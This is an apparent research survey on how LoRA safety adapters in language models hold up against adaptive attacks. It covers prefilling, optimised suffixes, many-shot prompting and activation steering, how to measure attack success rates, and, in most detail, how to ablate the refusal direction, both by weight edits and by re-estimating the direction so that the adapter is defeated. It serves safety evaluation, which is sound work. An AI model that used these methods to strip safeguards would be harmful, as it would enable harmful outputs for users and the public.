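# Adaptive attacks on language models defended by safety adapters

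## Safety adapters, merged safety deltas and the attacker's access

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights arranged in matrices. A safety adapter is a small set of trained weights that developers add to the model to make it refuse harmful requests. Most safety adapters use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original matrices unchanged and trains a compact correction to each. Developers can ship the correction as a separate file or add it permanently to the model's weights, in which case it is called a merged safety delta. The defended checkpoint is the model as deployed, with its adapter active or merged. Attackers can do more than make plain harmful requests, and how well the correction resists them depends partly on how it works and partly on what the attacker can access.

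Models learn to refuse through refusal training. In the simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and fine-tune the model (continue its training) on the pairs. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists two common alternatives: direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of harmful and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward for safety. Most chat models have had some form of refusal training before anyone attaches an adapter. According to *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), this training suppresses a model's unsafe capabilities but does not remove them, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal.

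### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised the method to avoid storing a full copy of a large model for every task. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

Here W is a d × k matrix that stays frozen. Training updates only B, which is d × r, and A, which is r × k. The rank r is much smaller than d or k. The factor α/r, where α is a constant, scales the correction BA. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model behaves exactly as it did without the adapter.

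A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B is a single column of 4,096 numbers and A is a single row of 4,096, so there are 8,192 trainable numbers, or one for every 2,048 weights in the full matrix. Rank 16 needs 131,072 trainable numbers, which is still under 1% of the full matrix. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix at rank 4 in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB.

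The product BA can still alter every entry of W, but a low rank restricts how varied the changes can be. At rank 1, Ax is a single number for any input vector x, and the adapter adds that multiple of one fixed column, B, to the layer's output. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found this sufficient to teach a model to refuse. They fine-tuned three reasoning models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful questions paired with refusals. The adapters made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved more of their reasoning ability. When they varied the rank on the largest model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance of safety and reasoning ability. They tested safety on harmful questions with no attack added, and declared jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a refusal) out of scope.

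### Merging and what it changes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave weight differences a name and a simple algebra. If θ_pre stands for all the weights of a model before fine-tuning and θ_ft for the weights afterwards, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Anyone can add the vector τ, scaled by a factor λ, to a model θ of the same architecture: θ_new = θ + λτ. Adding τ to the original model with λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model. A negative λ shifts behaviour in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

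For a LoRA, the task vector equals (α/r)BA in every matrix the adapter covers and zero everywhere else. A merged safety delta is a task vector of this kind that adds refusal behaviour. Full fine-tuning also produces a delta, but not a low-rank one, so results for one type may not hold for the other.

An active adapter and its merged version compute the same function. With the adapter separate, a layer works out Wx, works out (α/r)BAx, and adds them. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition:

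Wx + (α/r)BAx = (W + (α/r)BA)x

The merged matrix computes the right-hand side. Each layer therefore gives the same output for a given input as it did before merging, and so does the whole network. Hu and colleagues recommended merging because it removes the extra computation at run time. *BYOD* (2026) tested merging on a language model converted to a different way of generating text, and found that it preserved overall behaviour while reducing the parameter count from 8.466 to 8.030 billion.

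Merging the adapter into the weights doesn't change the model's outputs, but it does change who can remove the safety update. An attacker who has the adapter as a separate file can choose not to load it, and one who has both the merged weights and the adapter can subtract the update BA to recover the original weights W. An attacker who has only the merged weights can't separate the two, but this is an obstacle only while the original model stays private. If the developer built the defended checkpoint on a public model, the attacker can download that model and use it without the update.

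This equivalence holds only up to rounding, which matters for small updates. Computers store weights at limited precision, so the merged matrix holds the nearest storable values to W + (α/r)BA, and a correction smaller than half a rounding step usually disappears. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss for a deliberately tiny adapter that improves coding behaviour in a 120-billion-parameter model. The median change to a weight was 1.5% of one rounding step in BF16, a common 16-bit format. Merging in BF16 removed about two thirds of the update's norm (its overall size). In a compressed release of the same model, which stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, merging removed 93% of the norm. More of the norm survives when the update is larger, and the share kept in BF16 rose from 7% early in training to 34% at the released checkpoint.

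Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found the same problem in adapters trained to make models ignore misleading hints. Merging into BF16 changed the results of 48 of 51 checkpoints by more than a tolerance they had set in advance. Neither group studied refusal, so their figures do not apply directly here. Still, a rank-1 safety update could be small enough for merging to alter its effect, so an evaluator who tests the separate adapter and ships the merged weights may have tested a different model from the one shipped.

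Some safety adapters have no merged equivalent, because no single fixed delta can reproduce a correction that varies with the input. *CLEAR* (2026) multiplies the safety correction by a number that a gate computes from each prompt, so the effective weights differ from one prompt to the next. *SafeRI* (2026), a design for models that also read images, opens or closes its gate while the model generates its answer, and while the gate is closed the model is exactly the frozen original. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) also leaves the original weights untouched and lets the operator adjust the strength of the safety behaviour at run time. A gate also gives an attacker a new target, since a harmful prompt that kept it closed would get the original model's answer.

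### Five attacks

Two of the attacks alter the model's internals. Ablation, or abliteration, removes the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream along which the model largely expresses refusal. The residual stream is the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models and could remove it either while the model ran or by an equivalent edit to the weights. Activation steering adds a chosen vector, multiplied by a strength, to the model's activations as it runs. The vector need not be obviously related to refusal. Li and colleagues steered models towards traits such as openness and sycophancy and found that this generally made harmful answers more frequent.

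The other three work through the text that the model reads and continues. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from them. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) attribute its effect to the way safety-trained models tend to refuse right at the start of an answer, so an agreeable opening bypasses the refusal.

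An optimised suffix is a string that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to the request. Finding one short suffix with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the best-known method, takes about 256,000 queries to the model, according to figures in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

Many-shot prompting fills a long context with example dialogues in which an assistant complies, then adds the real request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) found that the attack's effectiveness follows a power law in the number of examples, up to hundreds.

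### Measuring an attack

A static test uses the same set of prompts on every model. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. The two can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

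The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers count, and it may be a person, a classifier trained for the job or a general chat model with grading instructions. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version out in full. Given n requests and up to K attempts at each, let J(q, y) = 1 when the judge accepts answer y as a success on request q. Then

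ASR = (number of requests with J = 1 on at least one attempt) / n

An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% after one attempt and about 60% after 90, with no improvement in the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes three quantities that are all called attack success rate (ASR): the average over attempts, success on any of N attempts, and success with any of several attack variants. A fair comparison uses the same measure and the same number of attempts for both sides. For example, Struppek and colleagues tested 23 prefilling strategies in five versions each, and sent the bare request 115 times for the baseline to match.

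The choice of judge can change the figure even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they inspected only translated the request back into English. Language-model judges can also be unreliable. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful answers, while three chat models caught between 6% and 65%.

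Using the same judge for every system does not make the judge's errors cancel out. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, but their expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge's error rates differ between them. An adapter may well cause error rates to differ in this way, because it changes the wording of the answers the judge classifies.

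### Four levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who see only generated text, those who also see the model's output probabilities, and those who hold its weights. We make two additions to apply this scheme to safety adapters. First, some interfaces let users prefill the start of the model's answer, which requires about as much trust in the user as showing them probabilities. Second, a model with open weights may come with its adapter either merged into those weights or separate. The table shows what each level of access permits.

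| Attacker's access | Ablation | Activation steering | Prefilling | Optimised suffix | Many-shot prompting | Removing the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | No | No | No | Yes, searching on answers alone | Yes | No |
| Text plus prefilling or token probabilities | No | No | Yes, if the interface accepts it | Yes, more easily with probabilities | Yes | No |
| Open merged weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gradients | Yes | Only with the original weights or the delta |
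| Open weights, separate adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with gradients | Yes | Yes |

Many-shot prompting appears at every level because it needs only a long enough context window. At the two closed levels, the provider can also screen requests and answers with filters outside the model. Struppek and colleagues point out that anyone running an open-weight model locally can disable such filters, so refusals have to come from the weights.

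At the last level, an attacker can defeat the adapter without any of the five attacks. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes one command that disables every attached adapter and another that deletes a single adapter. This leaves the attacker with the original model and whatever refusals it already had.

### The quantity to measure

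How much lower is ASR with the adapter than without it, under the same attack? For an attack a, the protection that the adapter adds is

ASR(original model, a) − ASR(defended checkpoint, a)

Comparing the original and defended models under the same adaptive attack requires running the same procedure, with the same budget, afresh on each model. Reusing a suffix optimised on the original model, or ablating a refusal direction estimated before the adapter was added, tests the defended model only against a static attack. If the attacker can switch the adapter off, there is no difference between the two results, because both attacks target the original model.

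Mou and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers, then tested models with and without them on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts. The adapters reduced the attack success rate from 40.05% to 7.80% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.30% to 0.45% on Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts were fixed, so these large reductions are for an attacker who never adjusts to the adapter.

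## What a low-rank safety update changes in the model

A low-rank adapter can change each weight matrix along only a few directions. How much protection it can provide depends on how large a change refusal needs, which parts of the network the change affects, and which inputs trigger it.

### How small the update can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman began by measuring what full fine-tuning does. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model, gave it full refusal training, and computed the stable rank of the weight difference in each layer. For a matrix M this is

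intdim(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator is the sum of the squared singular values, which are the strengths of the matrix's separate directions, and the denominator is the square of the largest. A matrix with one dominant direction scores close to 1, and one with fifty equally strong directions scores 50. Most layers scored between about 40 and 100. Earlier work had traced refusal to one or a few directions, so Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that most of this change was unnecessary and had damaged the model's reasoning.

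They tested adapters on three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, two built on Qwen and one on Llama. They measured safety on StrongREJECT, a set of 310 policy-violating requests, and on BeaverTails, which covers 14 categories of harm. They used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B to label each answer safe or unsafe. The adapters roughly matched full fine-tuning on both sets.

They then tested which parts of the network needed updating. Each layer of these models contains an MLP block with three weight matrices. The gate and up-projections expand the layer's input, and the down-projection returns the result to the residual stream. In the 14-billion-parameter model, rank-1 updates to the up-projections alone balanced safety and reasoning about as well as updates to all three matrices. Updating only the down-projections gave a noticeably worse balance. Limiting the up-projection updates to layers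 17 to 32 of 48 made little or no difference, while updating only early or late layers gave worse results. The update to those middle layers consists of 16 rank-1 matrices with about 300,000 trained parameters in total.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model of an old task (reasoning) and a new one (safety). If C is the overall scale of the error, an adapter of rank r must leave an error on the new task of at least

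C(1 − r / intdim(new task))

whenever r is smaller than the new task's intrinsic dimension. A rank-1 adapter on a task of dimension 4 therefore leaves at least three quarters of C. Surplus rank damages the old task, by up to about C × surplus / intdim(old task). With a surplus of 7, that bound is about 6% of C for an old task of dimension 118.5 and 45% for one of dimension 15.5, two values from their simulations.

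The theory implies that LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved is simple. LoRA's poor trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, was taken as support for this. But this model is also much smaller than the others, and Mou and colleagues got good results with LoRA on ordinary chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The finding that rank 1 is enough comes from plain harmful questions, and refusing disguised ones may take a higher rank. Mou and colleagues, who trained on jailbreaks, used rank 8 by default and got their best result on a 14-billion-parameter model at rank 16. The two groups also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

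### Jailbreaks outside the training set

Mou and colleagues call their adapters safety patches. They trained the patches on prompts from SafeEdit, which wraps harmful requests in 15 types of jailbreak. They took the test prompts from WildJailbreak, which draws on real chatbot conversations, and SG-Bench, which applies six jailbreak techniques to harmful queries. The table extends the earlier results to SG-Bench, a third model and full fine-tuning on the same safety data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

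| Model | Safety training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, SG-Bench | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None added | 40.05% | 36.63% | 70.43 |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 0.85% | 69.47 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 0.08% | 67.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 18.30% | 10.82% | 54.48 |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 0.07% | 53.49 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 0.01% | 9.34 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 56.70% | 60.55% | 56.81 |
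| | LoRA | 7.15% | 0.06% | 53.36 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00% | 0.02% | 6.25 |

The adapters generalise beyond the requests they were trained on, and beyond plain requests. Every test prompt in these two columns uses some kind of disguise, although all the prompts were fixed.

Broader training data seems to strengthen the defence. In a second experiment, Mou and colleagues split the 15 jailbreak types into three groups and added one group per round. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 32.55% after the first round, 21.70% after the second and 14.55% after the third. Each round added more examples as well as new types, so the drop could be due to variety, quantity or both. The training objective matters too, as a LoRA trained with direct preference optimisation left the same model's attack success rate at 29.40%.

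*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues that LoRA consistently underperforms full fine-tuning on safety, because the directions relevant to safety are entangled with unrelated concepts and training struggles to isolate them. The table partly supports this, since full fine-tuning always gave the lowest attack success rates. But it also reduced the MMLU scores of two of the three models to below 10. Mou and colleagues found that these models often refused harmless requests, so their low attack success rates may partly reflect a tendency to refuse requests of any kind.

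### How separate the update is from the original weights

To explain why their adapters did so little damage, Mou and colleagues compared the directions in the update with those in the original weights. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = USVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions to which the matrix responds, the columns of U are the output directions it produces, and S holds the strength of each pairing. They took the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and of the update, and measured similarity by the largest entry of

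V_Δᵀ V₀

where V_Δ belongs to the update and V₀ to the original. Zero means that the two sets of directions are at right angles. Even in the most similar matrices, the LoRA updates typically scored below 0.1, while full fine-tuning generally scored above 0.4. They concluded that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's existing transformations.

The adapters' low score is about what unrelated directions would produce. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an inner product of around 1/64, or 0.016, and the largest of the 64 products in one comparison would be around 0.04. The high score for full fine-tuning is therefore the result that needs explaining. The comparison also uses only eight directions, a small sample of the thousands to which a weight matrix responds.

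Xue and Mirzasoleiman used different measures and found that LoRA updates overlapped with the original weights only slightly less than full fine-tuning updates did. They also deleted the part of the update that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. Safety scores dropped, and restoring them required scaling up the rest of the update. Some of the safety effect had apparently come from the overlapping part.

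The separation between a safety update and the model's original weights can explain why the model keeps its abilities, but it doesn't make the update hard to evade. If the adapter responds to one set of input directions and the original weights handle the task through another, a request could in principle avoid the adapter's directions and still use the ones the task needs. The jailbreaks that Mou and colleagues tested did trigger the update, since their adapters shifted the model's internal activations more than full fine-tuning did on those prompts, and less on harmless ones.

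### A rank-one example

A deliberately simple case shows two ways in which a safety update can fail. With b standing for the column B scaled by α/r, and aᵀ for the row A, a layer with a rank-1 adapter computes

y = Wx + b(aᵀx)

The number aᵀx measures how far the input x points along a. Suppose x has two coordinates, where the first increases with openly harmful wording and the second represents the task the user wants done. Let a = (1, 0), so only the wording affects the update. Let b be a unit vector in an output direction that later layers use as a cue for refusal, and suppose the model refuses when the output's component along b exceeds 2. The original matrix W adds nothing along b.

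A plain harmful request has x = (4, 3), so aᵀx = 4 and the model refuses. If the attacker rewords the request so that x = (0.5, 3), the total along b is 0.5 and the model complies. The new wording barely triggers the update, but the second coordinate, which encodes the task, is unchanged. If the attacker instead keeps the original request and later layers add −3 along b, the total falls to 1 and the model complies because those layers cancel most of the update. Ablation is the extreme case, in which the attacker removes everything along b.

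Training a stronger update counters only some of these attacks. Doubling b raises the overwritten total from 1 to 5, which restores the refusal, but it raises the reworded request only from 0.5 to 1, which is still too low for a refusal. It does nothing against complete removal. It would also raise a harmless question about killing a computer process, with a first coordinate of 1.2, from 1.2 to 2.4, and the model would refuse it.

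This is an illustration, and real networks depart from it in several ways. One is that the MLP isn't linear. For an input h, its output is

W_down[φ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h)]

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A rank-one update to the up-projection therefore adds

(aᵀh) · W_down[φ(W_gate h) ⊙ b]

to the residual stream. The direction of this vector depends on h, because the gate rescales each entry of b differently for each input. There is then no single fixed direction for an attacker to remove. On the other hand, the gate can block the update even when aᵀh is large. A rank-one update to the down-projection would add a fixed direction, as in the example, but this was the placement that worked noticeably worse for Xue and Mirzasoleiman.

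Higher ranks make evasion harder, though not by much in principle. An update of rank r adds b₁(a₁ᵀx) + … + b_r(a_rᵀx), and to avoid it entirely the attacker must make every term small or make the terms cancel. At rank 16, this imposes 16 conditions on an input vector with perhaps 4,096 dimensions, which leaves 4,080 free. An attacker limited to text is constrained mainly by which of those vectors text can produce.

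Adapters also act in many layers and on every token, including those of the answer. A request that does not trigger one update may still trigger another. But each update alters the activations that later ones receive, so when an early update is not triggered, the later ones can be weaker too.

### Which inputs trigger the update

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) gave an influential account of the first failure in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* They studied full fine-tuning rather than adapters, mostly in a small transformer trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with some content, and the combination determined whether it was unsafe, much as "design" is harmful with "bomb" but not with "bicycle". They trained the model to give an empty response to unsafe inputs, then decomposed the resulting change in its MLP weights into pairs of input and output directions,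 which work like a and b in the example.

Unsafe inputs had large components along the update's main input directions, and safe inputs had components close to zero. The output directions lay mostly outside the range of the original matrix, so the activations for safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters. Jain and colleagues also built artificial versions of jailbreaks. Some mixed a safe task with an unsafe one, and others expressed an unsafe task in symbols that had not appeared in safety training, much as a real attacker might use an uncommon language. Against one version of the model, these attacks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time. Successful attacks barely triggered the update, and the stronger the attack, the closer its activations were to those of safe inputs.

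They also moved the weights further in the direction that training had moved them, which corresponds to lengthening b. This made the weakest of their safety-trained models more robust to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

Similar clusters appeared in real models when the base and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B were compared on 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But the chat versions had other training on top of the base models besides safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

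Later work revises the account of where refusal comes from. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety training. They froze the weights and searched for a small set of MLP neurons that alone would produce refusals, while the rest of the model complied. In three models, they found such sets containing fewer than 1% of the neurons. Switching off the set in the base version of Llama-3-8B raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 48.43% to 91.19%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

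A safety update may therefore strengthen an existing mechanism, which would help explain why so few directions are enough. The model also seems to have more than one such mechanism, because separate searches found sets of neurons with only 26% overlap. If so, overwriting one refusal mechanism might not disable the others. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the search selected neurons for the same behaviour it then measured, while the random sets were not selected that way.

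Yu and colleagues then confined LoRA updates to the neurons they had found. With this restricted adapter, 5.66% of HarmBench attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B, compared with 16.98% for ordinary LoRA. On Qwen-2.5-7B, ordinary LoRA did better, at 0.63% compared with 6.92% for the restricted adapter. The tests used fixed requests rather than adaptive attacks, and the mixed results give little reason to think that an adapter must target particular neurons to work.

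Some jailbreaks do not make a request look safe. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes a test that separates the two by adding a question that reverses the usual answers, so that the model should accept if the request is harmful and refuse if it is harmless. If an intervention changes refusals but not these judgements of harmfulness, it has affected only refusal.

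Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three kinds of jailbreak. For each signal they took the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, at the end of the request for harmfulness and at the end of the formatting that follows it for refusal. The results differed by attack:

- DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness signal high and suppressed refusal.
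- PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed harmfulness but not refusal.
- CodeAttack, which presents the request as a code-completion problem, suppressed both, and its prompts looked much like harmless ones.

Jain and colleagues' account fits CodeAttack well but DAN poorly. A DAN prompt would still trigger an update that responded to harmfulness, so the attack would have to defeat the update at a later stage. The harmfulness signal also returned once the model began answering. Over the first 32 tokens, DAN and PAIR produced activations similar to those of openly harmful answers, but by then the model was usually too far into its answer to refuse.

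Chua and colleagues also trained a plain refusal adapter, a rank-32 LoRA, which shows how far this kind of training generalizes. A judge graded answers to 100 fixed prompts per attack. The scores below are average grades rescaled from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), so they are not success rates. PAP, one of the attacks, rewrites requests in persuasive language.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, original | With plain adapter | Qwen-2.5-7B, original | With plain adapter |
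|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.748 | 0.157 |
| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.728 | 0.275 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.417 | 0.505 |

The adapter greatly reduced compliance with reworded requests but slightly increased compliance with requests disguised as code. The size of that increase means little because each model was trained only once, but the adapter failed to help against the disguised requests. Chua and colleagues' method, which trains a LoRA to raise the harmfulness and refusal signals together, lowered the CodeAttack scores only to 0.290 and 0.340. They attribute the limited gain to both signals being weak on code-formatted prompts, which left little for the training to amplify.

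## Ablating the refusal direction

An attacker who has a model's weights can ablate the refusal direction instead of disguising a harmful request. This requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. How well a safety adapter withstands the attack depends on how much of the adapter's output lies along the direction the attacker removes, and on whether the attacker measured that direction on the defended checkpoint or on the original model.

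### Finding and removing the direction

Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream in every layer, at the formatting tokens that follow the user's instruction. At those tokens the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For a given layer and token, let μ be the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν the average over the harmless ones. The candidate refusal direction is

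r = (μ − ν) / ‖μ − ν‖

In this section, r stands for this unit vector, not the rank of an adapter. Each combination of layer and token gives one candidate. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions and kept the best. It had to stop refusals of harmful instructions when removed, cause refusals of harmless ones when added, and leave the model's other behaviour largely unchanged.

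To ablate the direction, the attacker replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

The number rᵀh is the component of h along r. Subtracting (rᵀh)r from h removes that component and leaves the part of h perpendicular to r unchanged. Arditi and colleagues applied this projection in every layer and at every token.

A case with two dimensions shows what this does. Suppose the average activation is (4, 5) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with h = (5, 5) has rᵀh = 3 + 4 = 7, and ablation gives

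(5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Ablation moves both averages to the same point, (0.16, −0.12). This always happens, because the difference between the averages lies entirely along r. Harmful and harmless prompts then no longer differ on average where the attacker measured. Individual prompts can still differ there, and later layers can create new differences.

The attacker can get the same result by editing the weights. Every vector in the residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier attention and MLP blocks. If no term in the sum has a component along r, the sum has none either. So the attacker replaces each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

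W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

and treats the embeddings and any output biases in the same way. The edited model computes exactly what the original would compute with ablation switched on, and anyone can share it as an ordinary checkpoint.

If the model has a LoRA, the sum also includes the adapter's output. A separately loaded adapter can still write along r after the attacker edits W, so the attacker must either merge the adapter into W before editing or also project r out of the adapter's matrix B. An adapter on the up-projections, a placement that worked well for Xue and Mirzasoleiman, needs no separate edit because it affects the residual stream only through the down-projection, which the attacker has already changed.

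On 159 HarmBench requests, the weight edit raised the attack success rate on Qwen 7B from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama-2 7B, it raised the rate from 0.0% to only 22.6% when the model ran with its default system prompt, the instructions placed before the conversation. Without that prompt, the edited Llama-2's rate was 79.9%. This higher figure is the relevant one for open-weight models because anyone running them can omit the system prompt.

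### What ablation leaves of an adapter

Suppose an adapter writes the vector b = 0.8r + 0.6s to the residual stream, where s is a unit vector perpendicular to r. Ablation removes 0.8r and leaves 0.6s. If only the r component triggers refusal in later layers, the adapter no longer contributes to refusal. If later layers respond to the component along b, as in the rank-one example, 0.6s retains 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the original signal. A request that scored 4 before ablation now scores 1.44, below the refusal threshold of 2.

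The attacker can remove more by measuring the direction again with the adapter active. Say that the original model separates harmful from harmless prompts by 1 unit along r, and that the adapter adds 4 units along b. The gap in the defended checkpoint is then

r + 4b = 4.2r + 2.4s

which gives a new estimate of about 0.87r + 0.50s. Projecting this out leaves 12% of b's length, compared with 60% when the attacker used the old direction. What remains of the adapter's signal also cancels what remains of the original one, so the average gap disappears. However an adapter splits its output between r and other directions, a fresh measurement takes the split into account.

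In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference this makes for real adapters. They trained rank-16 LoRAs on a mix of ordinary conversations and harmful requests paired with refusals. They then ablated the refusal direction, estimated from either the original chat model or the trained model. The table shows attack success rates on 500 harmful requests.

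| Model | Original model, ablated | With adapter, original direction | With adapter, re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5% | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4% | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9% | 75.6% | 77.5% |

With no attack, these adapters held the success rate to 0.2% or less. Under ablation with the re-estimated direction, they lowered it by only 9, 17 and 1 percentage points. An evaluator who reused the original direction on Llama-2 would have concluded that the adapter lowered the success rate by 70 points.

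Re-estimating the refusal direction can weaken the attack. Xie and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's activations on harmful requests. Ablating the original direction succeeded 48.0% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the re-estimated one. The disruption apparently spoiled the new estimate but left intact the mechanism that ablating the original direction removes. An adaptive attacker would try both directions and keep whichever worked better.

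### One direction or several

If refusal depends on a single direction, an adapter might help by adding others, but if it already depends on several, ablating one should not be enough to remove it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that there are several. They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. Adding a direction had to make refusals more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

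They found entire regions of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They call these regions concept cones. A cone with perpendicular basis vectors v₁, …, v_N contains every combination

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_N v_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each in turn. Cones of up to five dimensions mediated refusal in every model they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones of higher dimension than smaller ones.

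A cone of refusal directions does not by itself make refusal harder to remove. If ablating any one direction is enough to remove refusal, the attacker has more directions to choose from and the model has no backup. Directions that work independently would be evidence of a backup, but perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B, the other also became weaker in later layers. Perpendicular directions do not interfere within one layer, but the nonlinear computation between layers can mix them.

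They therefore looked for pairs that meet a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions are independent if ablating one does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other in any layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They found several directions independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another. Each new direction tended to be a weaker attack than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate rose with each additional direction ablated, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers brought no such gain.

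This suggests that the model has partly separate refusal mechanisms. The main weakness of the evidence, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers. They had produced those answers by ablating the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favoured variations on one mechanism.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined whether all kinds of refusal share a direction. They estimated directions for 11 sets of prompts, some harmful and others incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they overlapped but were clearly distinct. Adding any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly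 affected the style of the refusal.

Ablation distinguished the directions better. Removing the single direction estimated from harmful prompts nearly eliminated safety refusals, which are the ones that matter for a safety adapter, but the model still declined 30% to 50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or unsupported requests. Removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals of every kind.

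The two positions are compatible, because removing one well-chosen direction disables most safety refusals in an ordinary chat model even though other directions also influence refusal. Designers could try to train an adapter to use those other directions so that refusal survives the loss of one, but an attacker could then remove several at once.

### Safeguards designed against fine-tuning

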